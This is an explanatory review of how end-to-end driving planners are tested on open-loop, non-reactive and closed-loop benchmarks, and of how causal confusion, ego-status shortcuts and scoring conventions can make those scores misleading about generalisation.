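# Testing whether driving planners generalise: evidence from open-loop, non-reactive and closed-loop benchmarks

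## Driving planners, biased data and three ways of testing

A driving planner is the part of an automated driving system, or sometimes the whole system, that outputs the path the car should follow over the next few seconds. Engineers used to build these systems as a chain of separate modules that detected objects, predicted their movement, planned a path, and turned the plan into steering and braking. An end-to-end planner replaces the chain with a single trained model that goes from sensor data to a planned path. Most end-to-end planners learn from recorded driving, which contains regularities that a model can copy without using whatever made the driver act. Researchers therefore test planners on several benchmarks, some built from real recordings and some from simulation, and often take good results across them as a sign that a planner has learned the right things.

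### What a planner takes in and how it learns

Researchers call the car that the planner drives the ego vehicle. In NAVSIM, a benchmark that Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2024) introduced in *NAVSIM*, the planner receives images from eight cameras, a cloud of distance measurements from laser scanners, the car's current speed and acceleration, and a navigation goal with three possible values: left, straight or right. It can also use up to a second and a half of earlier frames. Its output is a series of future positions and headings covering four seconds, which a separate controller converts into steering and acceleration. The ego vehicle's own motion data, such as speed, acceleration and turning rate, are its ego status. (Dauner and colleagues put the navigation goal under the same heading, although it describes where the route leads and says nothing of how the car is moving.)

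Older networks mapped a camera image directly to a steering command. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, a survey by Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), explains that trajectories have largely replaced steering commands because engineers can check whether a planned path would cause a collision or cross a road boundary, which is hard to do with a steering angle alone.

Planners are usually trained by imitation learning, in which they learn to reproduce what an expert driver did in recorded situations. The recordings supply pairs (X<sup>t</sup>, A<sup>t</sup>), where X<sup>t</sup> is the sensor data at time t and A<sup>t</sup> is the driver's action. A loss function measures the gap between A<sup>t</sup> and the output π(X<sup>t</sup>) of the planner's mapping π, and training adjusts the model's parameters until that gap is small.

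The loss measures only the gap, not which parts of X<sup>t</sup> produced the answer. One model may brake because there is a pedestrian in the image, and another because of something that merely tends to accompany braking, but if their outputs are the same, their losses are too. Testing on held-out recordings, a standard practice in machine learning, does little to help here, because whatever accompanied braking in the training recordings also accompanies it in the held-out ones.

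### Shortcuts and causal confusion

A dataset bias is a regularity in the training data that holds less often, or not at all, elsewhere. A conspicuous one in driving data is that most of the driving is uneventful. About 75% of the scenarios in nuScenes, a widely used set of real recordings made for tasks such as object detection, consist of simple straight driving. Dauner and colleagues tested a car that ignores its cameras and holds its speed and heading constant. On their unfiltered data, it scored 79 out of 100 on the PDM Score, which combines safety, road keeping, progress and comfort, while the human drivers' own paths scored 91.

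A shortcut is a decision rule that works on the training data because of such a bias and fails when the bias is absent. *CausalVAD* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes how one could arise at junctions. If the cars ahead brake mostly at junctions in the training data, a planner may learn to slow down at junctions whether or not a car ahead is braking. It would then slow down needlessly at empty junctions and react slowly to a car braking on an open road.

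Causal confusion is the special case in which an imitator mistakes something correlated with the expert's action for its cause. The standard account is *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019), which also calls it causal misidentification. The paper opens with two imitators of the same design. Model A receives an image of the windscreen and the dashboard, where an indicator lights up whenever the driver brakes. Model B receives the same image with the dashboard masked. Both reach a low training loss, but on the road B drives well and A does not, because A has learned to brake when the light is on. The light is an effect of braking, so nothing turns it on when there is no human at the pedals.

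A confounder, meaning a factor that influences both an input and the expert's action, links the indicator light to the driver's next action. Here the confounder is the driver's previous action. A driver who was braking a fraction of a second ago has lit the indicator and is probably still braking.

The brake-light case is hypothetical, but de Haan and colleagues tested the same problem in simpler settings, using two simulated control tasks and three Atari games. They trained two versions of a network on the same demonstrations and gave one version the expert's previous action as an extra input. In the games, this input was a symbol printed on the screen. All the networks predicted held-out expert actions almost perfectly. Once they were in control, those with the extra input needed many more demonstrations to reach the same reward, or never reached it. In Pong, the network with the extra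 input had lower error on held-out data but played worse.

A follow-up supports the diagnosis. The three researchers trained a network that could run on any subset of its inputs, tested different subsets in the environment and kept those that produced the highest reward. In both control problems, this procedure dropped the previous action, kept the true causes and recovered most of the lost reward within tens of attempts.

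The paper has less evidence for driving. It reproduces a result by Wang and colleagues, who trained imitators in the video game GTA V with and without a record of the car's past positions. The version with the record predicted held-out driving better (a perplexity, or prediction error, of 0.834 against 0.989). When driving, however, it covered little more than half the distance and averaged 6.49 collisions against 3.38, though with a wide spread in both figures. Since the designs were otherwise the same, the extra input probably caused the worse driving. The natural reading is that the network used the record as a stand-in for the driver's previous action, but Wang and colleagues did not test this.

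Ego status, which includes the car's current speed and acceleration, plays much the same role in a modern planner as the dashboard light in the illustration. Speed and acceleration result from what the driver has just done, and they predict very well what the driver will do next. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, found that ego status dominates results when researchers only compare planned paths with recorded ones. Masking ego status, as one masks a dashboard, is a poor remedy, because a planner needs to know its speed to work out when to start braking.

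### One stopped lorry, three tests

A planner could have a single rule: continue straight ahead at the current speed. Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 10 metres per second (36 km/h), 35 metres behind a stopped lorry in the same lane. In the recording, the human driver starts braking at this moment, at a steady 2 metres per second squared, and stops after five seconds and 25 metres.

An open-loop test compares the planned path with the recorded human path, without driving the plan. The L2 error is the average distance between planned and recorded positions. Here the planned positions are 1, 4 and 9 metres beyond the human's after one, two and three seconds, so the L2 error is about 4.7 metres. Tests on nuScenes usually add a collision rate, which measures how often plans run into other road users. The three-second plan ends 30 metres down the road, five metres short of the lorry, so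 it doesn't count as a collision.

An error of 4.7 metres is large, but it occurs in one moment among thousands. If the planner is 0.1 metres off in 99 quiet moments, adding this one raises the average error to roughly 0.15 metres.

A second later in the recording, the test places the ego vehicle back on the human's path, now at 8 metres per second and slowing. If the planner used a slightly richer rule and extrapolated from its current braking as well as its current speed, it would match the human exactly until standstill. It could do this without using any information about the lorry, because the ego status already reflects the human's braking. A planner that steered safely around the lorry would receive a large error for departing from the recording.

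Non-reactive simulation plays out one short plan while the other road users repeat their recorded motion. In NAVSIM, the planner receives the recorded sensor data once and outputs a four-second path that it cannot revise. The simulator moves the car along that path on a simplified overhead view of the scene, in steps of a tenth of a second. After 3.5 seconds, the front of the car hits the lorry. Hitting another vehicle sets the score for the whole scene to zero. Swerving safely around the lorry would not lose points for differing from what the human driver did.

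The outcome depends on where the scene starts. From 60 metres away, the same plan would end 20 metres short of the lorry and look harmless. To remove such easy scenes, Dauner and colleagues discarded every one in which constant speed and heading scored above 80. On the resulting test set, that baseline's score falls from 79 to about 21. Scoring a fixed plan can also be too harsh. A planner that would have started braking a second and a half later, with 20 metres left, cannot revise its first plan and scores zero, the same as one that would never have braked.

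In a closed-loop test the planner drives in simulation, so its actions determine what input it receives next. *Bench2Drive* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2024) does this in the simulator CARLA on 220 short routes, each built around a situation such as a cut-in, an overtaking manoeuvre or a detour. On a route with the lorry, CARLA renders new images as the car advances, the planner keeps producing the same output, and the car crashes after 3.5 seconds. The richer rule does no better, because no human has started braking and so it has no braking to continue. After the impact the speed is zero, so the rule prescribes standing still and the route remains unfinished. The crash and the missing distance both lower the Driving Score, which multiplies route completion by penalties for infractions. The route also counts as a failure in the Success Rate, the share of routes finished without an infraction.

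A planner that cannot see the road can still score nearly as well as established planners on a closed-loop average. Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026), in *Comfortably Stuck*, tested one on a ten-route subset of Bench2Drive. It ignored all sensor input, held a speed of 5 metres per second and steered towards the next target point on the route. Its Driving Score was 48.57, against 53.42 for UniAD and 52.37 for VAD, two of the most cited end-to-end planners. It completed two routes, while UniAD and VAD completed three each. The subset is small, and the target points give the planner much of the information it needs to steer. Even so, a planner that would hit a lorry every time on one route can earn a respectable average if it scores well enough on the others.

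### The benchmarks side by side

| | nuScenes | NAVSIM | Bench2Drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the images | Cameras on real roads | Cameras on real roads | Rendered by the CARLA simulator |
| Do other road users react? | No, the recording is fixed | No, they repeat their recorded motion | Yes |
| How long the planner drives | Not at all; the test compares a plan of about 3 seconds with the recording | 4 seconds, on one fixed plan | A route of about 150 metres, with constant replanning |
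| What is scored | L2 error and collision rate | PDM Score | Driving Score and Success Rate, with efficiency and comfort reported separately |

The NAVSIM column describes the original version. Newer work such as *Do Better Visual Representations Always Lead to Better End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2026) uses NAVSIM v2, whose extended score also covers traffic lights, driving direction and lane keeping.

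No column is best in every row. In the two benchmarks with real images, the planner's driving never changes what it sees next. In the one where it does, the images are computer graphics. This matters because of distribution shift, a difference between the situations seen in training and those met in testing. A planner that drifts half a metre from the expert's line soon faces views that the expert never recorded, and only the closed-loop test includes those views. A CARLA score cannot settle whether the planner's behaviour carries over to a real street.

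Guan and colleagues recommend combining benchmarks, so that any robust claim rests on at least one test with real recordings and one reactive closed-loop test. Tang and colleagues used three benchmarks for a planner designed to resist causal confusion. They evaluated it mainly on nuScenes and added NAVSIM and Bench2Drive to test how well it generalises.

Developers want to know whether a planner is causally robust, meaning that its plan changes when a true cause changes and stays the same when an irrelevant feature changes. For example, it should brake when the lorry is there and drive on when it is not, with everything else in the scene held equal. None of the three benchmarks makes that comparison in its standard form, so a planner could do well on all three without being causally robust. NAVSIM and Bench2Drive also each supply their own training data, so "one planner" may in practice be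 one network design trained separately for each benchmark, and it could learn different shortcuts from each dataset.

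## What causal theory says test scores can show

A planner that slows at every junction can match a set of recordings almost as well as one that also slows behind braking cars. Causal inference, the branch of statistics that studies the effects of deliberate changes, lets us calculate how close the two are and work out which tests could distinguish them.

### The junction shortcut as a graph

Three variables are enough to describe the shortcut. In this example, the scene context Z is whether the ego vehicle is at a junction, the perceived scene S is whether the car ahead is braking, and the expert's action Y is whether the human driver slows. Each arrow runs from a cause to its effect.

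```
        Z  (junction or not)
       / \
      v   v
      S -> Y
(lead car  (driver
 brakes)    slows)
```

Z is a confounder. Cars ahead brake more often at junctions (Z → S), and drivers also slow at junctions for other reasons, such as poor visibility (Z → Y). S and Y are therefore connected both by the direct effect S → Y and by S ← Z → Y, which statisticians call a backdoor path. *CADET* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) draws the same graph for planners in general, with a context variable that covers weather, road layout, traffic density and biases in how the data were collected.

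A planner that learns from S alone fits P(Y | S), the probability that the driver slows given what the lead car is doing in the recordings. This probability mixes the two routes. An intervention, written do(·), sets a variable to a chosen value and leaves the rest of the system unchanged. P(Y | do(S = braking)) is the probability that the driver slows if somebody makes the lead car brake, wherever the cars are. In the graph, this intervention deletes the arrow from Z to S.

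Recordings can supply this probability without any experiment, provided that Z is the only confounder and that both values of S occur in every context. The backdoor adjustment formula is:

P(Y | do(S = s)) = Σ<sub>z</sub> P(Y | S = s, Z = z) P(Z = z)

The ordinary P(Y | S = s) is the same sum with different weights. It weights each context by P(Z = z | S = s), the context's share of the moments when S has the value s, instead of P(Z = z), its overall share.

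Suppose that the recordings have these probabilities:

| | At junctions | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Share of moments | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Lead car is braking | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Driver slows when the lead car is braking | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Driver slows when it is not | 0.6 | 0.05 |

The lead car is braking in 31% of all moments. Of those moments, 77% are at junctions, and drivers slow in 93%. When no lead car is braking, only 9% of moments are at junctions, and drivers slow in 10%. The observed difference in the probability of slowing is about 0.83.

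The formula gives 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.85 = 0.88 with a braking lead car and 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.215 without one, a causal difference of about 0.67. Roughly a fifth of the lead car's apparent influence comes from the junctions.

### When the context is a good reason to slow

Averaging over the context removes the influence of junctions whether or not that influence is legitimate. When no car ahead is braking, drivers in the example slow with probability 0.6 at junctions and 0.05 on open roads. They are often right to slow at junctions, because crossing traffic may be out of sight. A planner that followed the adjusted probabilities would slow with probability 0.215 in both settings, which is too seldom at junctions and too often on open roads.

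The formula correctly measures how much the lead car changes the driver's behaviour, but it is not a rule for driving. A planner needs something closer to P(Y | S, Z), with every real reason to slow among its inputs. Somebody has to decide which parts of the context are real reasons, because the calculation is the same whether Z stands for junctions or for the colour of nearby buildings. Tang and colleagues, who train a planner with an approximation of the formula, added a learned gate to stop the correction from removing useful information.

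The graph also describes human drivers, not the planner that imitates them. A good planner should reproduce the effect of 0.67 on average, but a particular planner's agreement with the recordings is only weak evidence that it does.

Two simple planners, compared on the same figures, illustrate this weakness. Both slow at every junction. The first also slows behind every braking car, while the second ignores the car ahead. The first does what the human did in 92.2% of moments and the second in 87.3%. They behave differently only when the car ahead brakes where there is no junction, which happens in 7% of moments. Ignoring the car ahead could cause a crash in those moments, but an average over all moments hides most of the difference between the planners.

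### Looking for relations that hold everywhere

*Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) develops a way to find causes without running experiments, by comparing datasets collected under different conditions, called environments. The method relies on the idea that an outcome's relation to all its direct causes, taken together, stays the same when other things change, while its relation to mere correlates, or to only some of the causes, may change.

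Suppose a second city has the same kind of drivers but lighter traffic, so lead cars are braking in 30% of junction moments instead of 80%. Drivers then slow in about 71% of junction moments instead of 88%. The relation between slowing and the lead car alone also changes. When no lead car is braking, drivers slow in 19% of moments instead of 10%, because a larger share of those moments are at junctions. Only the relation that uses both inputs is the same in the two cities.

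Peters and colleagues turn this into a procedure. They test whether each subset of the candidate inputs has the same relation to the outcome in all environments, then keep only the inputs that appear in every subset that passes. If the tests have a 5% error rate, the chance of including a non-cause is at most 5%. This guarantee assumes that no environment changes how the outcome responds to its causes and, in the main version, that no hidden factor influences both the causes and the outcome. Most of their results also assume linear relations.

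This procedure is poorly suited to camera images, because single pixels do not cause a driver's actions. In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) therefore train a model to extract features for which the same final prediction rule is the best available in every environment. Their motivating example is a classifier that recognises cows by green pasture and fails on a cow at the beach. If 80% of the cows stand on grass in one set of photographs and 90% in another, the difference shows that grass is an unreliable cue.

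A numerical example in the same paper has the same structure as the dashboard light in the previous section. X<sub>1</sub> causes Y, and Y causes X<sub>2</sub>. The spread of X<sub>1</sub> and of the noise in Y differs between two environments. A standard regression on both inputs gives the cause a weight of 0.09 and the effect a weight of 0.91 in the first environment, and 0.05 and 0.95 in the second. A regression on X<sub>1</sub> alone gives it a weight of exactly 1 in both. This rule predicts less accurately in training than the other two, but it is the only one that still works if somebody sets X<sub>2</sub> by hand.

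### A cue that is present in every environment

All of this depends on the misleading cue varying. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026), a study of text classifiers, states this assumption and builds training sets in which the strength of the spurious correlation differs. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that randomly splitting one dataset in half would not provide this variation, because both halves follow the same distribution.

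Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, study a simplified problem with two binary inputs. In one case, a real signal is wrong 25% of the time in both training environments, while a spurious cue is wrong 10% of the time in one and 20% in the other. Ordinary training produces a model that relies on the cue, so if the cue later reverses and is wrong 90% of the time, the model is too. Invariant training produces a model that relies on the real signal, so the reversal does not reduce its accuracy. But if the cue had been wrong 10% of the time in both training environments, it would have appeared as stable as the real signal and more accurate, and the invariant model would have relied on it.

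The procedure of Peters and colleagues is more cautious here. If all the environments are identical, it identifies no causes, which avoids a false claim but leaves a developer without an answer.

Guo and colleagues make the same point about planners. When a misleading correlation holds in every environment, a planner depends on it strongly and consistently, so the dependence looks the same as dependence on a real cause. They therefore add outside information, a physical estimate of whether an object could affect the car. A hypothetical planner that brakes for lit brake lamps but ignores the shrinking gap illustrates the problem. It would pass any set of tests in which slowing vehicles always light their lamps, but would drive into a broken-down lorry with no electrical power.

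Some variation between environments is not always enough either. In another of Kamath and colleagues' cases, the cue was wrong 20% of the time in one environment and 25% in the other, while the real signal was wrong 10% of the time in both. After the cue reversed, the ideal invariant predictor had a loss of 0.18, ordinary training had 0.28, and a simplified linear form of the method had 0.38. The version people use in practice approximates this linear form.

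Invariant training also needs enough environments. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, analyse a model in which some features relate to the answer in a fixed way and d<sub>e</sub> others relate to it differently in each environment. In the linear case, invariant training finds the right predictor if there are more than d<sub>e</sub> environments, but otherwise it relies on the features that vary. Three environments would therefore be too few once three features vary, and driving footage surely contains many more. In the non-linear case, a predictor can look nearly perfect in training and get almost every answer wrong once the correlations reverse.

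Arjovsky and colleagues are more hopeful. Their theorem also requires many environments, but they report that two were often enough in their experiments. Both sets of results concern training on several environments at once. A developer who trains on one dataset and tests on three can conclude less. The tests can expose a cue that fails in one of them, but nothing in training steered the planner away from cues that hold in all three.

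Benchmark scores add a further difficulty because they average outcomes, while invariance is a property of the relation between inputs and actions. In the second city, agreement with human drivers falls from 92.2% to about 87.0% for the simple planner that responds to braking cars, and from 87.3% to about 82.1% for the one that ignores them. Both fall by 5.25 percentage points because the second city has more junction moments with no braking car, in which human drivers slow only 60% of the time. The size of the drop therefore doesn't show which planner uses the car ahead. Testing both planners with a braking car on an open road would distinguish them immediately.

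### Robust behaviour as evidence of causal knowledge

Invariance methods look for causes to obtain robust behaviour. Conversely, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that any agent that behaves robustly enough must have learned the causes.

In this setting, an agent observes some of the variables in its environment and makes a decision. It then receives a utility, a number that depends on the decision and the environment. A shift is a local intervention, which replaces a variable's value with a function of that value. Examples are fixing a traffic light at red, adding 5 metres per second to the lead car's speed, or swapping wet and dry roads. A mixture of local interventions applies one of several at random, with given probabilities. The agent's regret, δ, is the expected utility it loses compared with the best possible policy for the shifted environment.

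Richens and Everitt prove that if an agent has zero regret under all mixtures of local interventions, its policies determine the complete causal graph and the joint distribution of all variables that influence the utility. If the regret is at most δ, the policies determine an approximate causal model. The errors in its probabilities grow in proportion to δ when δ is small, and weak causal links may be missing. They also prove the converse for approximate models, that an agent with a good causal model can work out low-regret policies.

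The assumptions are as follows.

- The agent's decision does not change any part of the environment that affects the utility. Tasks of this kind are called unmediated.
- The best policy depends on the environment. Without this condition, which the paper calls domain dependence, an agent could be robust by always doing the same thing.
- The list of variables includes all common causes, and each variable has finitely many values.
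- The agent knows which shift has occurred but cannot retrain. Since coping with an unannounced shift is harder, the conclusion also covers agents that manage without this information.

The result holds for "almost all" environments. The exceptions are finely tuned cases, such as a variable that changes the spread of the utility but never its average.

The proof works by finding the point at which the agent changes its decision. Ceriscioli and Mohan illustrate this in *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks*, with numbers that can also be used in a driving example. Suppose the ego vehicle earns 1 point for braking when the lead car stops or for continuing when the lead car continues, and 0 otherwise. With the traffic light fixed at green, the lead car continues with probability 0.7, so the best decision is to continue. With the lead car forced to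 stop, the best decision is to brake.

If the first intervention is applied with probability q and the second with probability 1 − q, continuing earns 0.7q on average and braking earns 1 − 0.7q. The two are equal at q = 5/7. An observer who watches only the ego vehicle's decisions, and sees it switch at that value, can calculate that the lead car continues at green with probability 1/(2q) = 0.7. Repeating this with the light fixed at red gives the corresponding probability for red. If the two probabilities differ, the light has a causal effect on the lead car.

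An Alignment Forum post, *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, objects to the phrase "world model" in the paper's title. The theorem shows that an outsider can reconstruct a causal model from the agent's behaviour, but not that the agent contains or uses one. The objection is sound, but it matters little for testing planners, because causal robustness concerns how the plan responds to changes.

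### How far three benchmarks are from the theorem

Suppose a driving scene has only ten yes-or-no variables, such as whether the road is wet and whether a pedestrian is waiting. Each variable permits four local interventions: leave it alone, fix it at yes, fix it at no, or swap the two. Ten variables therefore permit 4<sup>10</sup>, or 1,048,576, combinations, not counting mixtures of interventions. The proof requires only some of these, but they must include combinations that change chosen variables while holding others at known values. A developer with nuScenes, NAVSIM and Bench2Drive has three environments, and the images, the selection of scenes and the scoring all change together between any two of them.

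The theorem does not cover some of these changes. Richens and Everitt keep the utility fixed, but each benchmark has its own scoring rule. They also set aside selection effects, and NAVSIM's designers selected its test scenes by removing the easy ones.

The theorem is also informative only when regret is low in every shift. UniAD and VAD each completed three of ten routes in the Bench2Drive subset described earlier, far short of the best possible driving. Low regret also means little when the task requires little adaptation. On NAVSIM's unfiltered scenes, even a car that held its speed and heading constant came fairly close to the human score.

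Retraining the planner for each benchmark changes the conclusion. Richens and Everitt show that if a training method yields low-regret policies across the shifts, then the combined training data from all the environments must contain enough information to identify the causal model. This result concerns the data and the method, so it does not establish that the planner trained for NAVSIM would handle a Bench2Drive route.

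The unmediated assumption is the least serious of the problems. Both nuScenes and NAVSIM satisfy it, because nothing in either reacts to the planner. Closed-loop driving violates it, because a car that changes lane alters the traffic around it. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends the result to such tasks. However, the algorithm in this workshop paper still requires the best policy for every mixture of local interventions and prior knowledge of how the decision directly affects its surroundings.

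Three benchmarks therefore cover far less than the range of shifts that the theorem requires. Richens and Everitt expect that robustness to a smaller set of shifts still reveals some causal knowledge, though less than the full model. If so, good scores support claims about the variables that the tests varied. Good scores on routes where cars brake both at junctions and on open roads would be evidence that a planner responds to the car ahead. They would not show how it responds to brake lamps if every braking car had working ones.

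### Why a score can fall between benchmarks

A fall in score is as hard to interpret as a stable score. The planner may have used a shortcut that worked on the first benchmark but not on the second. If so, restoring the pattern that the shortcut relied on should restore much of the performance. For the planner that ignores the car ahead, that would mean moving the braking cars back to the junctions. But the fall could also come from a harder mix of scenes, as in the second city, or from at least four other causes.

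A planner with a correct decision rule can still fail when the images it receives are unfamiliar. For example, a planner that brakes for stopped vehicles will not brake for a computer-generated lorry if it fails to recognise the lorry as a vehicle. Its behaviour then looks the same as that of a planner that never takes lorries into account. If the planner's design allows it, supplying the true positions of surrounding objects would show whether recognition was at fault.

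Small errors can also accumulate once the planner's own output moves the car. An uncorrected heading error of one degree puts the car 0.7 metres off its line after 40 metres, about the length of a four-second plan at 10 metres per second. After a 150-metre route, the car is 2.6 metres off and probably out of its lane. A planner trained only on recordings of well-centred driving may not have learned to steer back. Tang and colleagues argue that reliance on the car's own past motion amplifies such deviations, so drift and shortcut use can overlap as explanations. But a planner that uses no shortcut can drift too. If drift is the cause, the car should drive well at the start of each route and then get worse.

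A different scoring rule can lower a planner's score even when the driving is the same. For example, the safe swerve around the stopped lorry looks bad by L2 error but not by the PDM Score. The PDM Score and the Driving Score both run up to 100 but combine different things, so subtracting one from the other is meaningless. Applying two scoring rules to the same drives would show how much of a difference in scores comes from the rules.

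The last explanation is the controller, the component that turns a planned path into steering, throttle and braking. An open-loop test has no controller, so a planner can score well there with paths that a particular controller follows badly. In the lorry example, the human driver stopped 10 metres short. At 10 metres per second, a controller that braked half a second late would use up half of that margin, even if the planned path were identical to the human's. Researchers can check for this by giving the controller a path known to be good and measuring how closely the car follows it.

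## Open-loop tests on recorded drives

Most open-loop results for end-to-end planners come from nuScenes, which contains 1,000 scenes of about 20 seconds each from Boston and Singapore.

### Scoring a plan on nuScenes

At each test moment the planner outputs six positions, one for every half second of the next three seconds. Researchers report the L2 error at 1, 2 and 3 seconds, then average the three figures.

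In the earlier lorry example, the human brakes from 10 metres per second at 2 metres per second squared, while the plan stays at 10 metres per second. After t seconds, the plan has covered 10t metres and the human has covered 10t − t² metres, so the gap is t² metres.

| Time (s) | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planned position (m) | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 | 30 |
| Recorded position (m) | 4.75 | 9 | 12.75 | 16 | 18.75 | 21 |
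| Gap (m) | 0.25 | 1 | 2.25 | 4 | 6.25 | 9 |

There are two conventions for turning these gaps into a score, as *BEVCast* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) explains. UniAD's code averages the gaps at exactly 1, 2 and 3 seconds, which gives (1 + 4 + 9) / 3, the 4.7 metres mentioned earlier. The code for VAD and most later planners first averages all the gaps up to each of those times, which gives 0.63, 1.88 and 3.79 metres, and then averages these three values to get 2.10 metres. The same plan's error is therefore less than half as large under VAD's convention. *MOVER* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports its planner's error as 0.55 metres under UniAD's convention and 0.28 metres under VAD's. The L2 averages in the rest of this section follow VAD's convention unless the text says otherwise.

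For the collision rate, researchers place a box the size of the ego vehicle at each planned position and check whether it overlaps a recorded vehicle or pedestrian. In *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023) found that the usual code ran this check on a grid of half-metre cells. The grid was so coarse that about 2% of the human drivers' own paths counted as collisions, although none of the drivers had hit anything. The differences between planners were also tiny. Collision rates of 0.14% and 0.19% differed by two or three samples out of 4,819.

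*Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* describes two more faults. The code never rotated the box, so it misjudged cars in bends. It also averaged over time steps, so a plan that hit something at one of its six positions counted as a sixth of a collision. Li, Yu and colleagues corrected both faults and used a finer grid. In any version, though, if a planner brakes earlier than the human did, the recorded car behind may drive straight through it, and the plan counts as a collision.

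Most planners also receive a navigation command, which the benchmark derives from the recorded future. In the usual scheme, the command is "left" if the human's car moves more than two metres to the left within the next three seconds, so it tells the planner a little about the path it has to predict.

### Planners that see no images

Zhai and colleagues used these scores to test a planner that had no cameras or laser scanners. Their AD-MLP receives 21 numbers: the car's position and heading in four past frames, its current linear and angular velocity and acceleration, and the navigation command. A small network with about 283,000 parameters turns them into a path.

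With only past positions and headings as input, AD-MLP had an average L2 error of 0.97 metres. The error fell to 0.49 when acceleration was added, to 0.35 with speed as well, and to 0.29 once the command was also included. VAD-Base, the larger version of VAD, used cameras and ego status and had an error of 0.37, but its collision rate was slightly lower than AD-MLP's. The paper also lists UniAD at 1.03 metres, but that figure probably follows UniAD's stricter convention, so VAD is the fairer comparison. Zhai and colleagues called their own model an "impractical toy" and blamed the evaluation for its success.

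The same year, Li, Yu and colleagues removed the past positions from the input because a human driver had produced them. The resulting planner, Ego-MLP, uses only speed, acceleration, heading angle and the command. Its average error was 0.35 metres, still slightly better than VAD-Base. Continuing straight at the current speed, which involves no learning, gave an average error of 0.83 metres.

They traced this to the predominance of straight driving, which they put at 73.9% of nuScenes. On straight stretches, extrapolating the car's current motion is usually enough. More recently, Wang, Guo and colleagues extrapolated the car's motion for three seconds from its current turning rate and acceleration in each of 4,969 test frames. In 63% of the frames, the final extrapolated position was within two metres of the human driver's.

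### How ego status enters through the image encoder

An obvious remedy is to keep ego status out of the planning head, the part of the network that outputs the path, but this is not enough if the image encoder also receives ego status. Several published planners kept it out of the planning head and seemed to plan from images alone. UniAD and VAD both use an image encoder called BEVFormer, which combines the camera images into a top-down grid of features. Each grid cell starts as a query, a list of numbers that the encoder updates with information from the images. Before this update, BEVFormer converts the ego status into the same form and adds it to the queries, so the planning head can recover the car's speed from the grid.

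The role of ego status in BEVFormer is easy to overlook because removing it lowered the object detection score only from 51.7 to 51.5. Li, Yu and colleagues removed ego status from each place it was used in turn and found a much larger effect on planning. They also built BEV-Planner, a simple camera-based planner that trains without maps or object labels.

| Planner | Where ego status enters | L2 error (m) | Collision rate (%) | Curb Collision Rate (%) |
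|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight on at current speed | Sets the plan's speed | 0.83 | 1.08 | 8.62 |
| Ego-MLP (no images) | Planning head | 0.35 | 0.37 | 2.93 |
| VAD-Base | Nowhere | 1.25 | 1.09 | 3.82 |
| VAD-Base | Image encoder | 0.72 | 0.54 | 2.72 |
| VAD-Base | Encoder and planning head | 0.37 | 0.33 | 2.47 |
| UniAD | Nowhere | 1.03 | 0.77 | 1.93 |
| UniAD | Image encoder | 0.66 | 0.62 | 1.72 |
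| UniAD | Encoder and planning head | 0.46 | 0.37 | 1.59 |
| BEV-Planner | Nowhere | 0.55 | 0.59 | 4.26 |

Without any ego status, VAD-Base does worse than a baseline that simply continues the car's current motion. Misjudged speed could explain this result. A planner that always chose the right manoeuvre but misjudged its own speed by 1 metre per second would have errors of 0.75, 1.25 and 1.75 metres at the three horizons, averaging 1.25. VAD-Base's errors were 0.69, 1.22 and 1.83 metres. This doesn't prove that misjudged speed was the cause, and L2 error alone is not enough to rule out a failure to understand the scene. BEV-Planner's error of 0.55 metres suggests that images can supply much of the missing information.

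### Blank images and altered speeds

To test how a single planner uses its images, Li, Yu and colleagues changed the images given to a trained VAD-Base, with ego status in its planning head, without retraining it. Simulated snow, fog, glare or rain raised the L2 error from 0.37 metres to about 0.45. Blank images raised it only to 0.46, even though the planner's detection and mapping scores fell to zero.

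The other metrics changed more. With blank images, the collision rate rose from 0.33% to 0.54%, and the share of plans touching the edge of the road rose by half. VAD-Base evidently benefited from its cameras, but the average L2 error barely reflects that benefit.

Changing the reported speed had a much larger effect. Halving it raised the L2 error to 3.19 metres, and multiplying it by 1.5 raised the error to 3.20 metres. Setting it to zero gave an error of 6.16 metres, about twice as large, as expected if the planned path's length is roughly proportional to the reported speed. Setting it to 100 metres per second gave an error of 208 metres.

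Li, Yu and colleagues consider this sensitivity a safety risk. However, the speed test is weaker evidence of a shortcut than the blank-image test, because even a good planner would start its path at the wrong speed if it relied on a false speed reading. It is more worrying that the plans changed so little when the images were blank.

When the blank-image test was repeated on the version of VAD-Base without ego status, the L2 error rose from 1.25 to 4.33 metres, so this version did depend on its cameras. The version trained with ego status had apparently learned to use it as an easier source of the same information.

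### Counting plans that leave the road

Neither L2 error nor the collision rate heavily penalises a plan that runs off the road. Li, Yu and colleagues added the Curb Collision Rate, which measures how often planned paths touch the road boundary. Among planners with full access to ego status, Ego-MLP has the lowest L2 error, followed by VAD-Base and UniAD, but the order is reversed for Curb Collision Rate. When neither planner has ego status, BEV-Planner has about half of UniAD's L2 error, but its planned paths touch the road boundary more than twice as often.

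UniAD has an optional final step that moves its planned path away from other road users. This step lowered the collision rate from 0.62% to 0.51% but raised the Curb Collision Rate from 1.72% to 7.83%, because it did not account for the edges of the road.

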